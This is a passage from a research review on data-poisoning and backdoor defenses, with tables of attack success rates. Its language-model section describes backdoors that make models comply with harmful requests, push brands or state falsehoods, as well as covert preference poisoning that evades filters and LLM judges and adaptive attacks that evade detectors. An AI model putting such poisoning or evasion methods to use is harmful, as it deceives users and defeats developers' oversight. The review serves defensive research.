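Hong and colleagues also tried the indiscriminate attack by Steinhardt and colleagues from Case 1 on a linear classifier. The classifier lost 17.8% of its accuracy without a defense and 21.7% with one of the clipping settings. The attack placed its 4,320 poisoned points at only three locations, which Hong and colleagues call unrealistic. But Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker can disguise such copies with a little random noise.

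### The attacks behind these tests were fragile

The main results for the neighbor filter and gradient shaping on targeted attacks came from tests against feature collision or close relatives of it. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) found that the success of these attacks depends heavily on the exact conditions of the original experiments. They first reproduced four attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time, with 100 attempts per test. The original feature collision paper had used 30 attempts, and the original convex polytope paper had used 50.

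Ordinary data augmentation with random flips and crops cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of the convex polytope attack from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target image reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%. Some of the "clean-label" images were visibly damaged, including one of a cat that had become unrecognizable.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark in which the attacker can alter 1% of the training images, changing each color value by at most 8 steps. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10. In the middle two columns, the victim retrains only the last layer of a pretrained network, which the attacker may or may not know.

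| Attack | Original setting | Last layer, known network | Last layer, unknown network | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Not tested | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 26.0% |

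When an attack is fragile, almost any change to the training can look like a defense. Flips and crops stop more than three quarters of convex polytope attacks, so someone could present them as a new defense. But the attacker had prepared the poison for a different training procedure and could prepare it again for this one. The test doesn't show whether a defense removes the vulnerability or only disrupts poison that was prepared for other training.

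An attack that rarely works without a defense is also a poor test of one. If it succeeds only 2% of the time against an undefended network, a drop to zero is little evidence that the defense works. Peri and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only poison that had worked on an undefended network, but they tested only the kind of poison their filter was built to find.

Stronger attacks did exist. MetaPoison's success rate fell only from 95% to 76% when the victim added flips and crops.

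### Training against the poison itself

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, took this problem seriously when they tested their own defense. It adapts adversarial training, which normally means training a network on inputs altered to fool it, so that it learns to classify them correctly. Geiping and colleagues instead create new poison throughout training. For each batch of images, the defender

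1. splits the batch at random into a large "poison" part and a smaller "target" part;
2. picks a wrong label for the targets;
3. alters the poison part with five quick steps of an attack such as gradient matching, so that training on it would push the targets toward the wrong label;
4. trains on both parts with their correct labels.

The network therefore trains repeatedly on poisoned images alongside the target images they are meant to make it misclassify, with the correct labels. In the resulting latent space, poisoned images close to a target tend to get the target's label, so they no longer cause the network to misclassify the target.

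Geiping and colleagues found that poison prepared on an ordinary network hardly worked against a defended network. They didn't count this as evidence of robustness, because most changes to the training procedure would have had the same effect. So in their tests, the attacker trains a separate network with the same defense and settings, and prepares the poison on that network. They also strengthened many of the original attacks, since any defense can stop an attack that barely works.

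Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts without the defense and in none with it. MetaPoison's success rate fell from 69.5% to 10%. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, and zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. In the gradient-matching test, the defense reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and increased training time from 16 minutes to over four hours.

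The same paper compares several defenses against Bullseye Polytope, with 500 poisoned images and a victim who retrains only the last layer.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| Neighbor filter | 75% | 91.9% |
| Clipping with the most noise tested | 85% | 69.8% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 8 steps per color value | 5% | 77.8% |
| Training against poison | 10% | 88.6% |
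| Activation Clustering | 0% | 91.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 0% | 92.1% |

The two filters from Case 2 did best and were much faster than the new defense. But Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images and tested them in a setting that favors them, because so many poisoned images cluster around one target. The attack also wasn't designed to evade these filters, and both have failed against attacks that were.

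Against visible triggers, the new defense depends on the defender guessing what the trigger looks like. When the defender trained with patches of random noise, a noise trigger's success rate fell from 69.9% to 29.8%, but a small logo's fell only from 79.7% to 66.1%. Patches cut from other training images worked better, lowering both rates to about 26%.

### A guarantee against indiscriminate poison

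Ordinary adversarial training has a separate justification when the attacker alters the whole training set. It finds the worst small change $\delta$ to each image and trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that this limits the loss on the original data.

The core of the argument is short. Let $x$ be an original image and $x'$ the attacker's version, with no color value more than $\epsilon$ steps away from the original. If the defender trains against every change of up to $\epsilon$ steps, the original is one of the images covered, so

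$$\ell(\theta;x,y)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta;x'+\delta,y)$$

For example, if the attacker raises a color value from 100 to 108, a defender who covers 8 steps in each direction trains against everything from 100 to 116, which includes the original 100. The proof holds however the attacker chooses the changes, as long as they stay within the defender's limit. Tao and colleagues also found in experiments that adversarial training recovers much of the lost accuracy. They attribute this to the network relying less on faint features that are easy to alter.

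But the inequality doesn't guarantee that the right-hand side is small. If the attacker can prevent the network from fitting the altered images well, the loss on the originals may be high too.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, built an attack that makes the altered images less useful for training, with or without adversarial training. It alters the images to entangle the features of different classes. The attack first computes the center of each class in a network's latent space. One version then pushes images away from the center of their own class, and the other pulls them toward the center of another class.

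The attacker and the defender both had a limit of 8 steps per color value, so the attack stayed within the range the proof covers. The attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by 13.31 percentage points, about seven times as much as earlier attacks. This did as much damage as throwing away 83% of the training data. According to Wen and colleagues, the attack also works when the defender uses a larger limit, when only part of the data is poisoned, and against defenses adapted to it.

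This attack disproves the consensus that poison can hardly harm an adversarially trained network as long as the defender's limit is at least as large as the attacker's. The theorem still holds, much as the proofs about federated averaging did in Case 4.

Other attacks on adversarial training are harder to compare with the original claim. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) allowed changes of up to 32 steps, four times Wen and colleagues' limit. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues challenged their own earlier defense with poison that makes the trained network easier to fool with altered test images. They concluded that the defender needs a larger limit. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, also found ways to poison adversarial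 training.

### Which defenses have failed

Adversarial training against indiscriminate poison comes closest to being broken within its own threat model. The attack by Wen and colleagues refutes the strong claim that such poison does almost no harm to adversarially trained networks. But an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classifies about 85% of clean images correctly, so losing 13 points to the attack still leaves it usable. Adversarial training therefore keeps most of its protective value, because indiscriminate attacks can reduce a network trained without it to little better than guessing.

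The neighbor filter is weaker than reported. Bullseye Polytope, an attack not adapted to the filter, still succeeded against it 75% of the time, so there is little need for an attack designed to defeat it, and no one appears to have published one.

Gradient shaping had more modest aims. Its designers presented it as a promising direction and reported its failures themselves. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and allowed more poison, but they didn't redesign the attacks to get around the clipping and noise. Geiping and colleagues cite a later attack by Veldanda and Garg that gets around these defenses by processing the gradients in the same way while preparing the poison.

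Training against poison is the only one of the four defenses that has survived attacks its designers built specifically against it, and no outside team appears to have published a break since 2021. A stronger attack might still break it. The designers also tried running the defense's own procedure while preparing the poison, but they dropped the idea because it made the gradients too unreliable to follow and weakened the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues faced a similar obstacle with SVD-GCN in Case 5 and still broke that defense.

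## Case 7: Removing poison from language models and their training data

Most models in the first six cases are classifiers, many of them small enough to retrain within hours. Language models are harder to protect because of both how developers train them and what attackers may want from them.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a vast collection, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, poison can enter at any of these stages, and even through examples in a prompt.

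The attacker's goals are also less definite than with image classifiers, where a backdoor causes a particular wrong label that is easy to count. A backdoored language model might favor a brand, repeat a false claim or help with harmful requests, and someone has to judge which answers achieve the attacker's goal.

Finally, researchers can't afford to train the same model with and without poison, which would be the ideal way to measure the poison's effect. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that a single run can cost millions of dollars. The language-model experiments below therefore start from a pretrained model and add the poison later, usually during fine-tuning.

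### Filtering the fine-tuning data

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested in *Phantom Transfer* whether a developer can filter poison out of a fine-tuning dataset, even when the developer knows exactly how the attack works. They told one language model, the teacher, to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to everyday prompts. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable fondness for it. The remaining answers seemed to train a model only to be brief. One explains an API as "a software intermediary."

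Models fine-tuned on this data still picked up the teacher's preference. Draganov and colleagues asked each model 50 versions of "name your favorite" and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on similar data from a teacher with no such instruction almost never named it.

Phantom Transfer is based on subliminal learning, an earlier finding that a model can pick up another model's traits from unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. That effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different families, but Phantom Transfer works across families, for instance from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

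The tests covered ten defenses and a control that removed a random tenth of the data. In the table, "informed" means the defender knew the attack and the target, or had a clean version of the dataset for comparison. The figures are attack success rates on GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Defense | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
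| Unusual word counts, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language model as judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Spectral Signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation Clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The word-count filter and the judge both caught every poisoned example in a dataset with a conspicuous trigger word. But against Phantom Transfer, they flagged at most 5.8% of the examples, about the same share as they flagged by mistake in clean data.

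Rewriting the answers lowered the attack's average success rate from 58% to 36% across GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini and all four targets, so Draganov and colleagues are too pessimistic when they call the effect marginal. Rewriting didn't help for the United Kingdom on GPT-4.1 Mini, though. Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so the small differences in the table mean little.

The experiment's design partly explains the judge's failure. While preparing the poison, Draganov and colleagues had already used a similar judge, also informed about the attack, to delete suspicious examples, so the second judge found few that the first had missed. The attack is therefore adaptive with respect to the judge. It is more surprising that the remaining examples still carried the preference.

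The failure of the three filters from Case 2 is less informative. The filters look for a poisoned minority among clean examples, but in these tests every example came from the poisoned teacher. Draganov and colleagues also ran them on representations from a separate sentence model, not from a network trained on the suspect data. At most, the tests show that the filters fail against a stronger attacker than they were designed for.

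A backdoor version of the attack gives a fairer test, because only half of its 50,000 examples are poisoned. Models trained on this dataset favored Catholicism more when the prompt mentioned Reagan, and the backdoor survived both the informed judge and the rewriting. The reverse backdoor, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target, was much less effective.

The attack's strength depends on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 and 6,000. This makes weak filters even less useful, because removing poisoned examples doesn't weaken the attack unless it lowers their share. The uninformed version of the judge flagged 1.2% of the United Kingdom poison and 7.8% of clean examples. If those rates held for a half-poisoned dataset, the filter would raise the poisoned share to about 52%.

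Earlier work had found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, and that about 250 could be enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger word. A reader of the researchers' blog post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), suggested an explanation. Clean data never contain a rare trigger word, so they don't weaken the response to it, but they do counteract a general change in the model's preferences. If so, an attacker who wants such a change has to supply much of the dataset. An attacker could plausibly do this if a developer downloads a ready-made dataset or has another model write one.

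No one yet knows what the poison consists of. Draganov and colleagues also had a teacher model write answers while they pushed its internal activations toward the target. Many of those answers praised the target openly but mostly transferred the preference less well than the filtered answers did. In the blog post, the researchers write that they can't point to the poison in the data even when they know the target.

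Checking the finished model was sometimes easier. Asking the model directly about its preferences raised suspicion in every test of the ordinary attack, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model, but this worked much less well on backdoored models. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned data.

### Unlearning poison that the developer has found

A developer may find the poison only after training. Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Much of the interest in them comes from privacy laws that let people have their data deleted, but researchers often mention poison removal as another use.

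Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of these methods under generous conditions. The defender had a complete list of the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computing power spent on the original training. They ran the tests on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on GPT-2, a 355-million-parameter language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They compared the resulting models with one retrained without the poison.

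Some methods undid most of the damage from indiscriminate poison. With 2.5% of the training images poisoned, the image classifier's accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 89.2% after full retraining. Further training on only the clean images raised accuracy to 86.7%, and SCRUB, a method that uses one copy of the model to train another, raised it to 84.2%. Resetting and retraining the last layers lowered it to 43.3%. Two methods that reverse the training on the poisoned images reduced it to the level of random guessing.

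Targeted poison and backdoors were harder to remove. Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned the image classifier with gradient matching, the attack from Case 6, and GPT-2 with reviews containing a trigger word. No method matched retraining on both accuracy and removal of the poison. Further training on clean data, which had worked well against indiscriminate poison, typically failed. Reversing the training on the poison weakened the targeted attack on the image classifier but not the backdoor in GPT-2.

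They also devised a more sensitive test for leftover influence. Before training, they add random noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ to some of the examples and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they compute for each of these examples

$$I=\frac{g^\top\xi}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original input, without the noise. If the model has retained nothing of the noise, the values of $I$ follow a bell curve centered on zero. A positive average shows that the noise still influences the model.

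The usual test checks whether the model's loss on the deleted examples is suspiciously low, and most of the methods did well on it. The noise test still found traces after every method, though some methods weakened the traces in GPT-2.

Pawelczyk and colleagues give two explanations, which they checked on simple linear models. First, poisoned examples shift the model's parameters much further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing the shift takes more training than the budget allows. Second, the shift is almost at right angles to the updates that clean examples produce, so further training on clean data hardly reverses it. Similarly, in Case 3, fine-tuning on clean data left the backdoor's silent units unchanged.

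The paper's title overstates the results on indiscriminate poison, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. The attacks were also static, since none was designed to survive a particular unlearning method. To the extent that anyone had recommended these methods for removing poison, they are weaker than reported, but this isn't a break in the strict sense. *MUBox* (2025), a separate evaluation on image classifiers, also assumed that the owner had already identified the poison, and found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

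### Re-tests of backdoor defenses

Like the repairs in Case 3, other defenses try to remove or suppress a backdoor without a list of the poisoned examples. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for backdoors in language models, tested seven defenses against five existing data-poisoning attacks. The trigger makes the model refuse an ordinary request in one task and comply with a harmful one (jailbreaking) in the other. The table shows average attack success rates on Llama 2 7B for the six defenses with comparable figures.

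| Defense | Refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing how the model picks words | 18.0% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |

CleanGen compares the suspect model with a second model during text generation and replaces words to which only the suspect model assigns a high probability. CROW fine-tunes the model so that its internal activations change smoothly from layer to layer. Both nearly eliminated the refusal backdoors, but only CleanGen made much difference to jailbreaking.

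The 96.1% without a defense in the jailbreaking column is probably an error, since the benchmark's main results give 84.2% for the same attacks and model. If the lower figure is right, every defense except CleanGen had almost no effect. The backdoored models also complied with 33.3% of harmful requests without the trigger, so CleanGen's 42.2% may be close to the best a backdoor defense could do here. Image classifiers rarely have this problem, because they seldom give the attacker's label without the trigger.

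CleanGen and CROW did much worse when the attacker's goal was more open-ended. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B that made it recommend a particular brand or state a falsehood. Fine-tuning, pruning, CleanGen and CROW all left attack success rates between 64% and 96%, even for older attacks with handwritten triggers. CROW's developers worked on both this study and the benchmark, so bias against CROW is unlikely.

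*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results for CleanGen and CROW. On Llama 2 7B, both defenses reduced backdoors that bias the model for or against a topic, even when the attacker had full access to the model. In some cases they overcorrected, and a model with a positive bias became more negative than the original. The experiments used different models, goals and measures, so they don't settle whether the two defenses work against open-ended goals in general.

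How well a defense works also depends on the type of poison. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, tested four defenses on Llama 3.1 8B with three datasets and three kinds of trigger. The table gives average attack success rates for mislabeled and clean-label poison.

| Defense | Mislabeled poison | Clean-label poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 94.8% |
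| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

No defense worked well against both mislabeled and clean-label poison. To find out why, Zeng and colleagues split the models' activations into many simpler features and looked at the 60 that contributed most to each backdoor. With mislabeled poison, about half of these features became active mainly when the poisoned model was given the trigger. With clean-label poison, only about a fifth did, and more of the others were also involved in ordinary behavior. A defense that looks for an isolated response to the trigger would therefore miss much of a clean-label backdoor.

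Their own method resets suspicious features to reference values while the model runs. In most settings, it cut the attack's success rate to at most 10.8% for mislabeled poison and 15.4% for clean-label poison.

A defense can also fail because of where the backdoor is. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of four defenses (BEEAR, BEAT, Safe LoRA and Antidote) against a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors before the rest of the model processes them. None handled it reliably. Safe LoRA and Antidote modify other parts of the model, so they leave a backdoor in the embedding layer largely untouched.

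These re-tests show that BEEAR, CROW and RepGuard are weaker than reported when the type of poison changes. The re-tests used static attacks, so they don't show whether an adaptive attacker could break these defenses.

*Probe before You Talk* (2025) introduces BEAT, which screens inputs by adding a harmful request, the probe, to each one. The model normally refuses the probe, so if it stops refusing, the input probably contains a trigger. The paper also reports several adaptive attacks on BEAT. In one, the attacker knew the probe and trained the model to keep refusing it when the trigger was present. This cut BEAT's detection score to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

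BEAT's designers consider this attack unrealistic because the defender can choose from an almost unlimited number of probes. Kerckhoffs' principle partly supports them, since the probe is a small secret that is easy to replace. But their argument holds only if an attacker can't prepare for many probes at once. This evidence shows BEAT failing only against a stronger attacker who knows the probe.

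### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks and defenses had made little progress even on simple problems with image classifiers, and that language models make matters worse. They list seven difficulties and check which ones apply to each of six research areas. Poisoning and backdoors is the only area with all seven. Carlini, one of the four authors, also co-wrote the guide to testing defenses discussed at the start.

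Three of the difficulties are in defining the problem. There is no formal test for whether an answer is harmful or misleading, and no agreed limit on the attacker comparable to the 8 steps per color value in Case 6. The training data also lack clear boundaries, because the same content appears many times across the web in slightly different forms. Unlearning a topic is therefore not a precise task in the way that unlearning a single labeled photograph is, since knowledge of the topic may be spread over many documents.

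Attackers can follow a gradient to find stronger attacks on image classifiers, but this works poorly on text because text consists of separate words. For poison, researchers don't even have a good measure of what makes an example effective. Defenders have little hope of proving anything comparable to the certificates in Case 1, because they have neither a formal goal nor a limit on the attacker.

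Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. A defense that filters outputs with a similar model can then get a nearly perfect score even if it misses attacks, because the judge may miss the same ones. It is also hard to check whether a defense has made a model less useful, because people use these models for so many tasks. And companies update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

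Strong tests are still possible for some language model defenses. The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke 12 defenses against jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. However, those attacks change the input to a trained model, so each attempt takes much less compute than a new training run.

Rando and colleagues also discuss four opposing views, one of which is that the field looks stuck only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that researchers chose to make this move and could have set artificial limits for language models too. But they doubt that anyone can solve the full problem without first making progress on smaller, well-defined ones.

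Another view is that safety is simpler for language models because some outputs, such as instructions for a bomb, are wrong in any context, whereas each of an image classifier's labels is right for some images and wrong for others. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express harmful knowledge in many ways and split a harmful request into harmless parts. Knowing that some outputs are always wrong also helps little against attacks like Phantom Transfer, since a model can say that its favorite country is the United Kingdom without breaking any rule.

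Some researchers and companies think combining many safeguards to make failures rare may be enough. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but warn that complex and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Others point out that newer models are already harder to attack. A counterargument is that this may be progress against typical attacks, while protection against the strongest ones has barely improved.

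For work meant to advance scientific understanding, they recommend formal problems narrow enough to allow rigorous tests. The noise test by Pawelczyk and colleagues fits that description. It defines exactly what successful removal means and requires only one training run, though no real attacker would plant random noise in a model.

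## How often defenses are tested against attackers who know them

Each of the seven cases involves a defense that someone chose to attack, so they aren't a fair sample of all poisoning defenses. Judging the whole field requires knowing three rates, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose researchers have published 100 defenses. The designers of 60 ran an adaptive test, and outsiders later attacked 15 of the 100 and broke 13. The rate of adaptive testing is then 60%, the rate of outside attack is 15%, and the rate of failure among the attacked defenses is 87%. These rates aren't enough to estimate how many of the other 85 defenses would survive an attack. Most of them may be sound if the outsiders chose the 15 that looked weakest, but they may be no better than those 15 if the outsiders chose the most famous.

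For real poisoning defenses, researchers have properly measured only the first rate. A 2022 survey supports a minimum estimate of the second. Nobody has a general estimate of the third, partly because researchers rarely publish failed attacks. The study in Case 5 comes closest because Mujkanovic and colleagues chose their sample, seven of the 49 graph defenses on their list, before running any attacks.

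### What the 58% includes

The first rate comes from Abad and colleagues, who examined 183 papers. All but two appeared between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, five in AI and four in security. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, and roughly 77 papers don't. The share is 55% at the AI conferences and 67% at the security conferences.

The published figure covers the whole period and is not broken down by year. But three quarters of the papers date from 2023 or later, so it mostly reflects recent practice.

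The paper's introduction gives a very different impression, stating that defenses are "almost never tested against adaptive attackers" who know about the defense. The two statements can't both be right if they refer to the same kind of test, so the word "consider" is probably used broadly. Abad and colleagues recorded whether each paper tested an adaptive attacker and what that attacker knew, but they don't describe a minimum standard for the test.

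The attacks that teams call adaptive can range from a new attack that took weeks to design against their own defense to an old attack with a slightly changed trigger. A team might also borrow an attack that someone else designed against earlier defenses, such as the adaptive blended attack in Case 2. That attack has "adaptive" in its name, but it is static for any defense it wasn't designed to beat. Abad and colleagues themselves sometimes use the word this way, listing adaptive attacks alongside clean-label attacks as examples of stealthy triggers.

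The share of papers with a strong adaptive test is therefore probably well below 58%. It may be lower still outside these nine conferences, since the gap between the AI and security conferences suggests that reviewers' expectations matter. (In the 50-paper review of federated learning in Case 4, about 40% of the papers relied on simplistic attacks.)

The static tests have problems too. The two most common attacks are BadNets, by Gu and colleagues, and the blended attack. Abad and colleagues date the newest of the five most common to 2021. Only 9 of the 183 papers report how well hidden their attacks are. About 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on ImageNet-1K.

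### Eight broken defenses out of more than 70

Cinà and colleagues list four papers that present adaptive attacks on poisoning defenses. The papers report 11 breaks but cover only eight defenses, because three of them report breaking Neural Cleanse and two report breaking Activation Clustering.

Three of the eight are the sphere and slab filters from Case 1, which the survey counts as one defense, and Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures from Case 2. Another detects anomalies in network traffic. The remaining four inspect a trained model or its inputs:

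- Neural Cleanse searches the trained model for a small trigger pattern.
- ABS stimulates individual units in the network to find those that control its output, and uses them to recover the trigger.
- STRIP tests each input by blending other images into it.
- SentiNet finds the parts of an input that matter most to the network's answer and checks whether they are malicious.

The survey covers more than 70 defenses for image classifiers, including seven of these eight. By 2022, researchers had publicly broken those seven, or about one in ten of the defenses surveyed. Later attacks in Cases 2 and 3 broke five more from the survey: SCAn, SPECTRE, Fine-Pruning, ANP and, on some networks, I-BAU. That brings the total to 12, or roughly one in six.

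This is a minimum, since there may be other published breaks. However, Cinà and colleagues use a looser definition of "broken" than the one here. Their only entry for Spectral Signatures is Tan and Shokri's attack, in which the attacker controls training, although data-only attacks have since broken that filter too. Their table lists only successful attacks, so it can't show what share of attacked defenses were broken. It has no entries for defenses against targeted poisoning. The simpler explanation is that few people had attacked those defenses, though they could also be strong.

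The narrow choice of targets also affects how researchers judge new defenses. According to Abad and colleagues, STRIP is the second most popular baseline for new defenses, just ahead of Fine-Pruning. Adaptive attacks have broken both. None of the five most popular baselines is newer than 2021.

### Fifteen defenses with their default settings

Abad and colleagues also ran published defenses themselves, 15 by their count, although their table lists 16. They tested the defenses against five attacks, which were BadNets, the blended attack, WaNet (which slightly warps the image), AdvDoor (which adds the same faint pattern to every image) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack). The tests covered MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K, with four types of network and between 0.5% and 20% of the training data poisoned.

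Every defense ran with the default settings in its published code. The table shows results for seven of them at a 1% poisoning rate, averaged over attacks and networks. Without a defense, clean accuracy ranged from 72% to 91% on CIFAR-100 and from 58% to 82% on ImageNet-1K, depending on the network.

| Defense | CIFAR-100, attack success | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K, attack success | ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy |
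|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |
| PDB | 36.7% | 64.8% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Incompatibility Clustering | 65.7% | 68.5% | Did not finish | Did not finish |

Only Meta-Sift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data, worked on ImageNet-1K. It stopped the three attacks that were effective there and kept the network accurate at every poisoning rate. But on CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy fell to about 12%. No defense did well on both datasets. PDB, which plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's, was among the best on CIFAR-100 but didn't finish on ImageNet-1K within ten hours.

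NAD's accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet-1K equals random guessing among 1,000 classes. Its attack success rate there means little, since a network that gives every image the same label scores 100% if that label is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise.

A defender who cared about such a model would notice the collapse and change the settings. Abad and colleagues argue that default settings are the only fair and realistic choice, but they accept that using them probably made several defenses look worse than they are. The results therefore show how well the published code works on new data without tuning, rather than the best each method could do.

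Test results also depend partly on chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test on CIFAR-100 ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defenses, while clean accuracy stayed stable for most. They acknowledge that they tested a small selection of defenses, 15 out of 183, and only on image classifiers.

### A defense that passed its own adaptive test

Incompatibility Clustering, the last defense in the table, had done much better in its designers' tests, including an adaptive one. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, start from the idea that learning from poisoned images doesn't help a network classify clean ones, and vice versa. To make this precise, they define the error of a set $S$ in the presence of another set $T$ as

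$$\epsilon(S\mid T)=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[\text{error on } S \text{ after training on } S'\big]$$

where $S'$ is a random part of $S$ and $T$ combined, typically a quarter or a half. $T$ is incompatible with $S$ if adding it doesn't reduce the error, so that $\epsilon(S\mid T)\ge\epsilon(S)$. They prove that if clean and poisoned data are incompatible in this sense, down to every subset, then the smallest subset with the lowest error must be either all clean or all poisoned.

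Checking every subset is impossible, so the defense approximates the search. It trains a network on a random quarter of the data, keeps the images that the network fits best, and repeats this with a smaller and smaller selection. It removes the resulting cluster and starts again, until it has split CIFAR-10 into eight clusters. It then trains a network on each cluster, and these networks vote on the label of every image. The defense keeps an image if the most common vote matches its label, or if the image belongs to the better-fitted half of its class.

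Jin and colleagues counted a test as a success if the trigger worked on fewer than 1% of images. The defense succeeded in 134 of 165 tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It succeeded in 22 of 24 tests with a standard small-patch trigger on CIFAR-10, while the next best defense succeeded in 5.

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the algorithm and tried to spread the poison over many clusters so that no cluster would contain only poisoned images. The attacker first clustered the clean data, then poisoned the same share of images in each cluster. The defense succeeded in 20 of 24 tests. All four failures involved images of birds or cats that the attacker had labeled "dog".

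However, this attack hardly differs from the static one. Suppose one cluster contains 600 of the 5,000 airplanes in CIFAR-10, and the attacker poisons 5% of the airplanes. The adaptive attacker picks exactly 30 from that cluster. An attacker who picks at random also gets 30 on average, and usually between 20 and 40. The trigger and the labels are the same in both attacks. A drop from 22 successes to 20 could easily be chance. We also learn little from the test about an attacker who redesigns the trigger or adds correctly labeled images, as Qi and colleagues did in Case 2.

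In tests by Abad and colleagues on CIFAR-100, plain BadNets still succeeded 93.8% of the time against Incompatibility Clustering, compared with 97% to 99% without any defense.

The amount of poison is part of the explanation. Jin and colleagues state their poisoning rates as shares of one class, so their highest rate, 20%, means 1,000 poisoned images next to 5,000 real ones with the same label. Abad and colleagues state theirs as shares of the whole dataset, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class. If all the poison carries one label, a 5% rate puts 2,500 poisoned images next to 500 real ones. The defense keeps at least the better-fitted half of each class, here 1,500 images, so at least 1,000 poisoned images would survive that step even if everything else worked perfectly.

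The 93.8% is an average that includes such rates. At the lowest rate, 0.5%, the five attacks succeeded 55.9% of the time on average, but that rate still means one poisoned image for every two real ones in the target class, more than in any of the standard tests by Jin and colleagues. The new tests stay within their stated threat model, which allows an attacker to poison almost half of the dataset. Incompatibility Clustering is therefore weaker than reported, even against an attack not adapted to it. How well it would resist a well-designed adaptive attack that uses little poison is still unknown.

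The paper by Jin and colleagues is also one of the 183 in the survey, so it presumably counts toward the 58%.

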